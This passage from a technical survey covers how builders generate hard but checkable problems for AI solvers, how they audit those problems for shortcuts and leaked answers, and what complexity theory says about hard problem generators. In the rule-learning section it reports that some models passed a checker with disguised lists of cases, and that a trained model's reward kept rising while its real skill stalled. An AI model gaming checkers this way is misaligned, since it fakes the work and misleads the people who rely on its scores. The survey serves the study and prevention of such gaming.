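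A search for "bridge", "clockmaker" and "1931" might still find the right page, so the builder makes the clues vaguer. In the new version, the bridge opened "in the early 1930s", its designer "had first learned another craft", and the flood came "in the 1950s". But another bridge, Moss Bridge, opened in 1933, was designed by a former carpenter, closed after a flood in 1958, and appears on another brewery's label. It fits all the vague clues, though it would have failed three of the exact ones. Making the question harder has also given it a second correct answer, which the checker will reject.

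The builder would have to check every bridge to rule out a second answer completely. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a test that requires less work, in which one model writes vague clues and another searches for a different entity that fits them all. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) has six models answer each question three times and discards the question if more than 80 percent of the 18 answers agree on something other than the reference answer. Either test can miss a second answer that is as hard to find as the first.

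### Programs that write search questions

*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) automates the writing of such questions. Its builder takes a rare entity from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and searches the web for related entities. It then picks one of the entities found so far and repeats the search, until it has a network with a set number of links. It writes a question about part of this network and makes the details vaguer: an exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", a founder's name becomes an initial, and a market share becomes "less than 1%".

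OpenAI's o4-mini, with browsing tools, answered 47.3 percent of these questions correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 38.9 percent. The two models had scored 90.2 and 84.4 percent on an earlier set of training questions for web agents. Li and colleagues found that their questions do not always have a single answer, so some of the added difficulty is not real.

They also state that the reference answer always fits the clues, but one of their two printed examples casts doubt on this. It asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital and gives the answer as "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. Starting from a real fact does not help if the builder attaches the wrong fact to the question.

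Li and colleagues first trained models on just over 2,000 successful solutions, then used reinforcement learning. Their largest model, with 72 billion parameters, correctly answered 12.0 percent of BrowseComp questions, compared with 3.8 percent for the best earlier open agent they tested. They changed the training method as well as the questions, so the questions may account for only part of the gain.

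*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a simpler construction. The builder finds a name on a web page, searches for another page about it, takes a related name from there, and continues for up to ten steps. The solver must then trace the chain in reverse to answer the question. Two large open models answered 39 and 43 percent of these questions. Adding about a billion tokens of recorded searches to a model's pretraining data raised its score on a version of BrowseComp by about 3 points.

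In all these systems, the builder has the advantage because it can start from a page and follow any link, while the solver has to find the one page that fits. The builder needs no private information or better tools. In *KARL* (2026), the builder and the solver search the same collection of documents, and each of the solver's searches returns 20 results, compared with five for the builder.

The builder's advantage can disappear quickly as solvers improve. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the BrowseComp writers confirmed that an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not answer their questions, but a later version scored 51.5 percent. Published questions also lose value as their answers spread. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that BrowseComp's answers increasingly appear in papers and logs, where a solver may find them.

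### Questions from a document the solver cannot see

A builder can also use information that the solver doesn't see. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has one model play both roles. The model reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. It then acts as the solver and sees only the question.

One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun, 149.6 million kilometers. Early in training, the builder wrote a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later it wrote one about an imaginary planet whose moon and star are the same sizes as ours, with the moon 374,000 kilometers away. The solver had to find how far away the star must be for the moon to cover it exactly. The answer is the 149.6 million kilometers in the passage. A solver that knows the Sun's diameter can work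 this out, because the star is about 400 times as wide as the moon and so must be about 400 times as far away.

The solver makes eight attempts at each question. If $v$ is the variance of the results, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the builder's reward is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

Four successes earn the maximum of 1, one success earns about 0.37, and none earns about 0.04. A question in the wrong format earns −0.1, but nothing else checks whether the question is sound. This matters most for multiple-choice questions, which have four options. A solver guessing at random on an unanswerable question will be right a quarter of the time, and the builder will earn about 0.68 on average.

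The method worked fairly well despite this weakness. Training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 35.8 to 44.9 on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. When a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions instead, the score rose only to 43.0. In a separate comparison, the model reached 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them.

The builder can take its answers from the document however strong the solver becomes, but the document doesn't keep the questions hard. When Liu and colleagues tested later versions of the solver against the builder from step 200 of training, the solve rate rose from 55 to 85 percent by step 640. When they tested later versions of the builder against the solver from step 200, the rate fell from 55 to 35 percent. The builder therefore had to keep learning to write harder questions. The document would also give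 the builder less of an advantage if the solver could find it by searching the web.

### States that someone has reached

The answer to a computer-use task is often a state of the computer, such as a corrected spreadsheet in the right folder. Suppose an agent explores an office program and ends up with a sorted table, a chart, and a PDF of both. The builder can save the first and last states and ask the solver to get from the first to the last. Even if the agent was clicking aimlessly, its actions are a solution. They will also work for the solver as long as it starts from the same state, can take the same actions, has enough time, and uses software that responds in the same way.

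Robotics researchers used a related idea before language models could operate computers. *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* (Florensa, 2017) describes training a robot arm to slide a ring to the bottom of a peg, with a reward only for finishing. An untrained arm almost never finishes by chance, so training starts with the ring already at the bottom and moves the arm at random to get nearby starting positions. The arm practices from positions where it succeeds between 10 and 90 percent of the time, and more random movements from those positions produce starting points farther away. The arm learned to finish from a wide range of positions, while standard methods without this curriculum failed.

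The builder needs only one finished state, but the method works backward from it, so the movements must be reversible. If the task is to put a ring on a peg, moving the ring off shows that the new position can be reached from the goal, but the arm has to get from that position back to the goal. On a computer, a random action might delete a file that the solver cannot recover. Saving the state before the agent acts avoids this problem, because the solver can start from the saved state and only has to go forward.

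Also in 2017, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced asymmetric self-play, in which one agent plays two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while, and Bob then has to repeat or undo what she did. Alice's reward increases with the time Bob takes and decreases with the time she takes herself.

### Testing the start and the end

*UI-Mate* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent builds tasks for an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. A generator creates a starting state $\mathcal{E}_0$ and a finished state $\mathcal{E}^*$. A separate agent writes the checker $R$ from the task specification, without seeing how the generator produced the finished state. The task must then satisfy

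$$R(\mathcal{E}_0)=0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*)=1.$$

Suppose the task is to move the March invoices into a new folder called "Paid". A checker that only tests whether the invoices still exist fails the first condition, because it accepts the computer's initial state. A checker that looks for a folder called "Paid invoices" fails the second, because it rejects the finished state. A checker that only looks for a folder called "Paid" satisfies both conditions, even though a solver can pass it by creating an empty folder.

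Tencent had a language model audit checkers that had satisfied both conditions, and about 18 percent still didn't match their instructions. Of the faulty ones, 40 percent were too strict, 23 percent tested nothing meaningful, and 19 percent checked the wrong thing. Tencent therefore also tests each checker on a plausible but wrong end state and on a different correct one.

The two conditions also do not prove that the solver can finish the task, because the generator must produce both states but does not have to get from one to the other by clicking and typing. This saves the builder a lot of work, since writing a finished spreadsheet with code can be much easier than editing one through the screen.

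The difficulty of these tasks depends heavily on the files. Spreadsheets and documents written by a language model tend to be short and uniform, so Tencent uses real ones where it can. Attempts at office tasks took 58.4 steps on average with real files and 38.5 with artificial ones.

Tencent's 27-billion-parameter agent scored 77.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of computer use, up from 52.5 percent for the model it started from. On a similar test for Windows, its score rose from 47.1 to 66.2 percent. Its training also included imitation of successful attempts, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from the tasks with checkers.

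### Fixing the solution before the environment exists

The generator in *UI-Mate* creates the environment and the finished state together, while the Amazon system in *AutoGym* starts from its blueprint of the valid solutions.

In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether his vendors in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark this quarter". The blueprint defines this as a comparison between the share of on-time deliveries from his metals suppliers and a threshold in a policy table. The system then creates one table of 800 deliveries and another of 200 policies, with traps such as a threshold for a different measure and results that run over two pages. Finally, it runs the blueprint's calculation on the finished tables, which shows that 78 of 96 deliveries, or 81.25 percent, were on time, below the threshold of 90. The solver gets only the vague question and access to the tables.

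Running the calculation on the finished environment prevents some errors, but the answer can still be wrong if the data is inconsistent. In another example from *AutoGym*, a school has completed 20 of 24 evaluations on time, but the table gives its completion rate as 84.6 percent instead of 83.3. The reference answer uses the wrong rate, so it puts the school 0.4 points below a target of 85, and only answers within half a point of that are accepted. A solver that did the division itself would answer 1.7 points and be marked wrong.

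Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the tasks, and the system repaired or discarded faulty ones. The table gives the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, averaged below 0.3 over eight attempts. It uses the same threshold for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Set of tasks | Kept after repair | Hard for Opus 4.6 | Hard for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, easier settings | 297 of 350 | 10.0% | 33.4% |
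| Office tasks, harder settings | 280 of 350 | 39.0% | 70.0% |
| Dates and schedules | 92 of 100 | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| Office tasks written by human experts | does not apply | 21.5% | 40.0% |

Before repair, 57 percent of the office tasks with harder settings, or about 200 tasks, had seemed hard for Opus. Afterward, about 109 did, so nearly half of the apparently hard tasks were either faulty or easier once repaired.

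The builder kept its advantage over Opus on many of the harder office tasks, where the solver has to work out which records and rules the question refers to. It mostly lost that advantage on the tasks about dates and schedules, which the system had aimed at weaknesses it found in gpt-oss-120b. Opus scored at least 0.8 on 89 percent of those tasks.

The evidence from training is limited. An 8-billion-parameter model's reward rose steadily over 500 training steps on 600 generated instruction-following tasks. This shows the tasks were learnable, but the experiment did not test whether the model improved at anything else.

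### What a head start is worth

*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of the builder's advantage. The builder, an open model called GLM-5.2, creates a simulated computer for an imaginary person and fills it with several days of messages, purchases and files. The model then explores this computer and writes tasks that combine websites, online services and local files, with a hint for each.

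Agents based on GLM-5.2 and two other open models succeeded 45.6 percent of the time when given a hint containing some of what the builder knew, and 21.3 percent of the time without one. Even with hints, they failed more than half the time because many tasks take dozens of steps, and an agent that knows what to do can still make mistakes along the way.

Wang and colleagues accept a task only if at least one of six attempts succeeds. Three of the six attempts include a hint. The checker must also reject the untouched starting state, as in *UI-Mate*. After these and other checks, they kept 53 percent of the proposed tasks.

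To see how much each check matters, they removed the checks one at a time and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the resulting tasks. Without the start-state test, the model's success rate on held-out tasks fell from 21.6 to 3.1 percent. A drop this large is hard to explain, because the test had led to only about one revision for every 20 accepted tasks. Other differences between the two training sets may have caused much of it.

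Training on the full set also improved scores on tests written by other groups. On eight such tests, a 35-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 42.8 to 53.4. The model was first trained to imitate 100 successful attempts by GLM-5.2, then trained on the generated tasks with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 48.1, about half of the full gain.

The tasks were also difficult for a much stronger solver. On 33 held-out tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra succeeded in about 60 percent of single attempts, and it failed all eight attempts on nine of the tasks. However, the three open models had together solved more than 95 percent of the full set at least once. Models like the builder could therefore complete most of the tasks occasionally but not reliably.

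## Finding and removing shortcuts

A problem with a shortcut can pass every test of soundness, because the solver earns the same reward whether or not it uses the intended skill. Answer-first construction is prone to shortcuts because the builder shapes the whole problem around the answer. There are four kinds of shortcut, and the builder has to look for each in a different place.

### Four kinds of shortcut

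Sometimes the answer can be read directly from the problem statement. A polynomial in factored form shows its roots, and a Lyapunov system built with unit-length vectors contains a square root that reveals the gradient. Anyone who knows what to look for can find this kind of leak by reading one problem.

A solver can detect a statistical trace only by combining many small clues. One example is the 4/7 bias toward the hidden assignment in simply planted 3-SAT. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found such traces in two sets of template-based questions about images and videos. In one set, more than half the counting questions had the answer 2. The other set asked which of two objects was closer. Books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and a bookcase was the right answer in none of the 42 that mentioned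 one.

The problems may also cover such a narrow range that one special trick solves them all, as with the products that always have 23 as a factor and the planted formulas that Gaussian elimination can solve. Any one of these problems may be a fair test, but a solver trained on thousands of them learns a method that fails on problems outside that range.

Finally, the solver's environment may contain the answer. For example, a code repository may still include the code as it was before the builder broke it.

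A builder can look for all four with a series of five tests.

### Attack the problems with cheap methods

The builder starts the audit by trying methods that should fail, such as giving the most common answer every time, predicting the answer from the length of the problem statement, or running a fast algorithm made for a special case. If one of these does well, the builder has to decide whether it is a shortcut or a legitimate technique, like testing the divisors of a polynomial's constant term as possible roots.

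Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, ran a simple attack on GooseReason-0.7M, a collection of about 700,000 multiple-choice problems. *Golden Goose* (2026) introduced the collection as a way to make checkable problems from ordinary web text. The builder hides a key passage of a document and has a language model write wrong alternatives to it. Because only the right option is original text, a solver might learn to recognize the model's style instead of reasoning.

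Xin trained a classifier to tell right options from wrong ones using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly 56.2 percent of the time, which is a weak signal because guessing gives 50 percent. For code the figure was 41.6 percent, worse than guessing. In all ten code problems that Xin inspected, the wrong options differed from the right one by a single token, such as "<" in place of ">", which leaves almost no difference in style.

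To test whether a solver would use the trace, Xin trained one small model on the original problems and another on paraphrased ones, then put an unparaphrased wrong option into test problems as a lure. The lure lowered the first model's accuracy by 2.1 points and the second's by 2.7, so training on the original data did not make it more effective. This is weak evidence that the trace is harmless, because training lasted only 60 steps and the first model scored 28.3 percent on ordinary problems, where guessing gives 25. A model that learned so little probably did not learn the shortcut either. The lure was also written by a model, so a solver that had learned to favor original text would not clearly have favored the lure.

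Low-compute attacks test only the tricks that the builder thinks to try. WalkSAT fails on the "deceptive" planted formulas, for example, but they might still contain a bias that a trained model could use. The builder therefore also needs a test that can detect patterns the builder hasn't anticipated.

### Hide what the solver should need

In the next test, the builder removes a part of the problem that the solver should need and trains a model on what is left. Suppose a builder has 500 four-choice problems, hides the statements, and leaves only the options. A model that guesses will get about 125 right, with a standard deviation of

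$$\sqrt{500\times 0.25\times 0.75}\approx 9.7.$$

If a model trained on other problems from the same generator gets 205 right, or 41 percent, that is 80 more than expected by chance. The difference is about eight standard errors, too large to be luck. The model would get the same score if a leak gave away 21 percent of the answers and it guessed on the rest.

The calculation assumes that the right option is equally likely to be in any position. If the answer is C in 30 percent of the problems, the model has to beat 30 percent, not 25. The calculation also assumes that the problems are independent, which they are not if several come from the same answer or source. When Brown and colleagues stopped splitting questions about the same scene between the training data and the test, the score of one of their probes fell from 43.0 to 38.8.

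A test for shortcuts should include training, because a model can learn shortcuts that it doesn't use at first. Brown and colleagues gave a language model only the text of questions about images and videos. Before training on these questions, it scored about 25 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos, and about 24 on MMStar, whose makers had selected questions that require the image. The researchers then trained the model on four fifths of each set and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had covered every question. Its score rose by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but by only 5.4 on MMStar, a difference that the first test had not shown. A solver in reinforcement learning sees thousands of problems from one generator, so the shortcuts it can learn matter more than those it can guess at the start.

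The test can miss small leaks. With 500 problems, a trace that gives away one answer in 20 raises the expected score by less than two standard errors. The test can also miss a trace split between the hidden and visible parts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, using pairs of sentences where the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together determined the answer. A model given only one of the sentences can only guess, but a model given both can answer from the code words alone.

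They found a milder version in real data. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1 percent of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which would hardly help a person, raised this to 74.6 percent. With that one extra word, the model solved 15 percent of the problems that the ordinary test would have classed as hard.

A high score with part of the problem hidden does not prove that solvers use the shortcut when they see the whole problem. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes sentence pairs edited so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Models that saw both sentences still got most of them right. A possible shortcut in training data is still worth investigating, because reinforcement learning rewards any method that gets the right answer.

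### Rename and reorder irrelevant details

If the names in a problem should not matter, a correct answer should still work after the builder changes them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to catch models that list cases instead of finding a rule.

Their tasks came from an answer-first generator published a year earlier in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025). The generator chooses a hidden rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", and creates random trains. It then runs the rule on each train to determine its direction, and keeps trains until it has equal numbers going east and west. The solver sees each train's cars and direction, and has to write a rule that separates the two groups. Many differently written rules can be right, so the checker runs the solver's rule on the listed trains instead of comparing it with the hidden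 one. It accepts the rule if every direction is correct.

A solver can pass this check by writing "train0 goes east, train1 goes east" and so on, copying the directions from the statement. Some models disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1". To detect this, the 2026 study ran each answer again on a copy of the task with every train and car renamed. Answers that depend on the old names fail on the copy, but a rule about red cars still works.

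The study used 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. On the hardest 250, GPT-5-nano found a real rule only 3 percent of the time but passed the original checker with a list on 184 tasks, so that checker alone would have scored it at about 77 percent. GPT-5 used the shortcut on 4 of the 1,000 tasks. GPT-5-mini never used it at its lowest reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and 83 times at high. Eight models that the researchers classed as trained without verifiable rewards never used the shortcut, although the researchers had to infer the training method for OpenAI's models.

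Helff and colleagues found clearer evidence about the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on these tasks for about 500 steps. One copy earned rewards from the original checker. After about 250 steps, its reward kept rising while its score on renamed tasks leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The other copy earned rewards only for answers that worked on renamed tasks, and its gap stayed near zero.

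Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A solver could still list the eastbound trains by description, as in "has a short red car and a long blue one, or has three white cars", and the list would work on the renamed copy. The builder can catch this by using the hidden rule to label new trains and testing the answer on them. But if the original trains fit two different rules, this test may reject an answer that fits every train the solver was given. Renaming also doesn't remove statistical traces, such as the 4/7 bias in a planted 3-SAT formula.

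### Test on problems built another way

A solver that has learned the intended skill should also do well on problems from a different generator. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves a theorem about the limits of efficient generators and shows how misleading it can be to test a solver on problems from the same generator that produced its training problems.

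The researchers' task was to decide whether one database query is contained in another, meaning that every result of the first is also a result of the second, whatever the database contains. For example, "customers in Paris who bought a lamp" is contained in "customers in Paris". No known method is fast on all such problems, so they had a theorem prover label a small set of random pairs, then made 99 variants of each pair using changes that preserve the answer. For instance, adding a condition to the first query can only remove results, so a contained query stays contained.

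Yehuda and colleagues trained five neural networks, each on 15 million pairs of queries. Accuracy averaged 94.2 percent on 500,000 new pairs made in the same way from new starting pairs. They then tested the networks on two sets that a solver had labeled directly. The first contained all 537,477,120 possible pairs with two conditions in each query. Accuracy there was far lower, even though answering "no" every time would have scored above 90 percent. Accuracy was lower still on the second set, which had 250,000 pairs with ten conditions in the first query and eight in the second. Containment held in about half of those pairs. They concluded that the networks had learned a property of the generator.

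The list of changes suggests that this property might be the relative length of the two queries. For contained pairs, the builder could add conditions to the first query or remove them from the second. For the other pairs, it could only add conditions to the second. Over a chain of 99 variants, the relative lengths could come to indicate the answer. Both independent test sets use fixed lengths, so a solver could not find the answer by comparing them. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the ten-condition queries may also be harder.

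Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, compared the two orders of construction. Each of their problems gives some facts about Alice, such as "Alice is tender", and rules such as "if tender, then hypocritical", and asks whether she has a certain quality. Their rules-first generator picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer. Their answers-first generator decides which qualities Alice has, then picks facts and rules consistent with them. Both generators can produce every possible problem of this kind.

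They trained BERT, an early language model, on problems from each generator, using data sets of 560,000 problems. The table gives its accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a problem requires. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Training data | Test data | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
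| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 66.9 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Answers first, altered | 97.2 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

The model trained on answers-first problems had the best score on problems of that kind but did little better than chance on two-step rules-first problems. The model trained on rules-first problems did better when tested on the other kind, but it also failed on the longest problems. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a BERT model by hand so that it solved every problem, which shows that the network was large enough for the task.

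Mixing the two sources did not solve the problem either. A model trained on both scored at least 95 percent on new problems from the same mixture. But it scored barely above chance on six-step problems from a slightly altered answers-first generator, whose problems tended to allow more alternative proofs. BERT is small by today's standards and answers without writing out steps, so current models might learn more from the same data.

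Part of the explanation is a trace that both generators leave. Adding a rule may add conclusions about Alice but never removes any, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "yes". In the rules-first data, the answer was "yes" for 92.7 percent of the problems with 80 rules. The answers-first data shows a similar pattern, so a solver that only counted rules might do better than chance on both. Testing on a second generator can therefore miss a trace that both generators leave.

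A solver may also do badly on the test without relying on a shortcut, because the new problems are harder or unfamiliar, as barrier functions were to the backward-trained Lyapunov model.

### Search the environment for the answer

For tasks with files and tools, the builder also has to check what the solver can reach. The builder can search every file, earlier version and installed package for the reference answer or a distinctive part of it, such as an unusual function name. The builder can also read the solver's commands to see where it found its information in successful attempts.

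Some developers have a language model do this inspection. *T1* (2026), which describes training for agents that work by typing commands, used a model to audit generated tasks for leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution, weak checkers and hidden requirements. One pass accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and marked 3,251 as borderline.

A clean verdict from such an audit is not very reliable. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check the instructions, checker and environment setup of 14,399 similar tasks for faults, including "answer leaks", where the instructions or a file reveal the expected answer. GPT-5.4 judged 35.8 percent of the tasks to be free of faults, and the most common fault was a checker that accepts unsolved tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 120 of the tasks without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94 of the 105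 tasks GPT-5.4 had judged faulty, but on only 6 of the 15 it had judged clean.

A text search will miss an answer in another form, such as a compiled copy of the missing code. Searching the environment also can't find an answer that the solver learned in earlier training, as GPT-5.2 had learned the parameter `edit_only`.

### What repairs cost

Some repairs take little work. A computer can expand a polynomial or delete a repository's history in moments, and testing answers on a renamed copy only requires running the checker again.

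Statistical traces cost more because the builder usually has to discard problems. Suppose that among problems with a certain feature, a share $m$ have the less common answer. To balance the answers, the builder keeps all of these and an equal number of the others, which is $2m$ of the total. To end up with as many problems as before, it has to generate

$$\frac{1}{2m}$$

times as many. The most lopsided feature determines the cost for the whole set if the builder also wants to keep the original mix of features.

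Zhang and colleagues balanced the number of rules in their rules-first data for problems with up to 80 rules, which made up about 90 percent of the set. They had to generate 5.6 million problems to keep 560,000. Going up to 110 rules would have required generating more than 100 times the original number. Balancing raised accuracy on six-step answers-first problems from 57.3 to 68.1 percent, but it removed only one trace.

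Removing several shortcuts together takes many more problems. Among problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8 percent have the answer "yes", so balancing them takes about 5.5 times as many problems. If the builder also considers the average length of the rules, it can find a group in which 97.5 percent have that answer, which raises the factor to 20. Adding the number of rules raises it to 55.6. Other combinations may require even more problems, and the builder can't list every statistic that a solver might use.

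Discarding problems can also change the mixture of skills a benchmark tests. Brown and colleagues removed 54 percent of VSI-Bench using hand-written filters. The score of a model trained on similar questions then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video, but only from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. Removing the same number of questions at random did not widen the gap between the two scores. However, the filters removed 85.7 percent of the medium questions about relative direction and only 2.3 percent of the easy ones.

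A repair can also create a new trace. The repairs to planted 3-SAT that balanced single literals still left a bias in pairs of literals. The train generator's mirror sampling option pairs each eastbound train with a westbound one that differs only in details relevant to the rule. This prevents accidental patterns in the other details, but it lets a solver find the relevant detail by comparing the two trains. Helff and colleagues used this option only for the five easiest of their 20 levels.

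Other repairs can damage the problem. Xin wanted to paraphrase all the options in GooseReason so that right and wrong ones would have the same style. But in the code problems, a wrong option may differ from the right one only in having "<" instead of ">", and a model asked to paraphrase it might correct the error and produce a second right answer. Xin therefore had the model change only variable names, comments and formatting in code.

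After each repair, the builder has to repeat the audit with stronger models than the ones that guided the repair. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a set of multiple-choice questions whose makers selected incorrect options that fooled a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model, solved the set easily.

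## Whether a problem can be harder than its builder can solve

When people say that a builder can set problems it could not solve, they may mean any of three claims:

- A problem can defeat its own builder, which would fail if it saw only the problem statement.
- A problem can defeat every efficient solver, including solvers much better than the builder.
- A builder can produce all the hard problems of a given kind, including those outside some special subset.

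Problems that their own builders cannot solve are easy to find. A program that can only multiply could not factor the products it publishes. AlphaGeometry's deduction program produced theorems that it may be unable to prove without the extra points in its random diagrams. But these problems may be hard only because their builders are limited, and another solver may find them easy. The other two claims are much stronger. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, has results on both.

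### Easy to check and hard to solve

Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. They sort yes-or-no questions into classes:

- **P** contains the questions that an efficient method can answer.
- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient checker can verify. Whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution is one of these, because a satisfying assignment proves that it does.
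- **coNP** contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. Nobody knows a general way to write short proofs that formulas have no solution.

SAT is the version of 3-SAT that allows clauses of any length. It is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and an efficient program can translate every other NP question into it. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP.

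Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96 percent in late November. If they are equal, every problem with an efficient checker also has an efficient solver. A solver could find a satisfying assignment by testing whether the formula still has a solution with $x_1$ set to true, fixing $x_1$ accordingly, and moving on to $x_2$.

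A builder needs problems that are hard on average, meaning that every efficient solver fails on a good share of the problems the builder produces. P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee this, because it would still be true if only one formula in a trillion were hard and nobody could find the hard ones.

### Invulnerable generators

Abadi and colleagues made this requirement precise with a game. The builder receives a length $n$ and randomly generates a problem of that length and an answer to it. The solver sees only the problem, and wins if it finds any correct answer, even one that differs from the builder's.

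A builder is $\alpha$-invulnerable if, for every efficient solver, there are infinitely many problem lengths at which the solver succeeds with probability at most $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, every efficient solver fails on at least a fifth of the problems at those lengths. The simple generators for planted 3-SAT and subset-sum problems do not meet this definition when the formulas have enough clauses or the numbers have enough digits.

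The definition allows the hard lengths to be far apart or too large to use, and they can differ from one solver to the next. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that a builder who needs secure problems in practice would want hard lengths of a usable size and a way to find them.

### The link to one-way functions

Invulnerable generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, because each can be turned into the other.

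Suppose a builder has a one-way function $g$. The builder picks a random $w$, computes $x = g(w)$, and asks the solver for any input that $g$ maps to $x$. The builder already knows one answer, $w$, and the checker only has to run $g$ on the solver's answer and compare the result with $x$. The solver has to invert $g$, which is hard by definition.

Now suppose instead that a builder has an invulnerable generator. The generator is a program that makes random choices, such as coin flips. Let $r$ be the list of these choices, and let $g(r)$ be the problem that results, without its answer. Calculating $g$ is easy because it only requires running the generator. A solver that could invert $g$ would also be able to solve the problems:

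1. It takes a problem $x$ and finds a list of choices $r'$ for which $g(r') = x$. This list may differ from the one the builder used.
2. It runs the generator with the choices $r'$, which produces $x$ together with an answer.
3. It submits that answer, which is correct because the generator only produces correct pairs.

Since no efficient solver can solve enough of the problems, none can invert $g$ reliably either, so $g$ is one-way.

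The second argument applies to every efficient answer-first construction. For example, when a builder makes integration problems by differentiating random functions, $r$ determines the function and $g(r)$ is its derivative. Keeping the program secret doesn't help, because the definition covers every efficient solver, including those that happen to contain a copy of the program.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that P does not equal NP, since an efficient method for all NP problems could invert any easily computed function. So no builder can currently prove that its problems are too hard for every efficient solver. The best available evidence is that capable people and programs have tried and failed to solve them.

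Even a proof that P ≠ NP might not establish that invulnerable generators exist. Abadi and colleagues describe an imaginary setting in which every program can consult the same extra source of information. In that setting, P and NP differ, but no invulnerable generators exist. Many standard proof methods remain valid with or without such a source, so those methods cannot prove that invulnerable generators exist from P ≠ NP alone.

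### A generator that uses any available hardness

Abadi and colleagues also proved a completeness theorem: if any NP problem has an invulnerable generator, then SAT has one. The proof constructs a universal generator from a numbered list of all possible generators.

The universal generator assigns each problem length to one program on the list. Program 1 gets every second length, program 2 every fourth, program 3 every eighth, and so on. At a length assigned to program $m$, the generator picks one of the $2^m$ lengths just below it at random, runs program $m$ at that length, and pads the resulting problem to the right size. If program $m$ produces hard problems at one of those lengths, the generator has a $1/2^m$ chance of picking that length. So if every efficient solver fails on 80 percent of program 3's problems, every efficient solver fails on at least 10 percent of the universal generator's.

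A standard translation then turns each problem into a SAT formula and its answer into a satisfying assignment. A final filtering step recovers the invulnerability lost by picking lengths at random.

The universal generator works without anyone knowing which program on the list is hard. If factoring turns out to be easy, the generator still works as long as another program on the list is hard. The theorem also means that the leaks in simply planted formulas come from the planting method, since other formulas can encode any hard solved problem that exists. However, the construction is useless in practice. If the first hard program were the millionth on the list, the generator's guaranteed share of hard problems would start at no more than one in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

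### Filtering out solved problems

Abadi and colleagues call filtering the most natural way to increase invulnerability. The builder generates problems, tries to solve them, and discards the ones it solves.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 problems and every efficient solver fails on at least 200 of them, so $\alpha = 0.2$. If every efficient solver fails on at least 600, the builder already has more than it needs. Otherwise, some efficient solver can solve more than 400, and the builder discards the problems that solver solves, leaving fewer than 600.

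Now consider any other efficient solver. Running it together with the one used for filtering gives a combined solver that is still efficient, so it must fail on at least 200 of the original problems. The filter did not discard any of those 200. The new solver therefore fails on at least 200 of the remaining 600 or fewer, which is at least a third. In general, one round of filtering raises $\alpha$ to

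$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

If the share of guaranteed failures starts at 0.2, successive rounds raise it to 0.33, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.8. Each round doubles the ratio of guaranteed failures to the rest, so ten rounds raise that ratio from 1:4 to 256:1, a share of 0.996.

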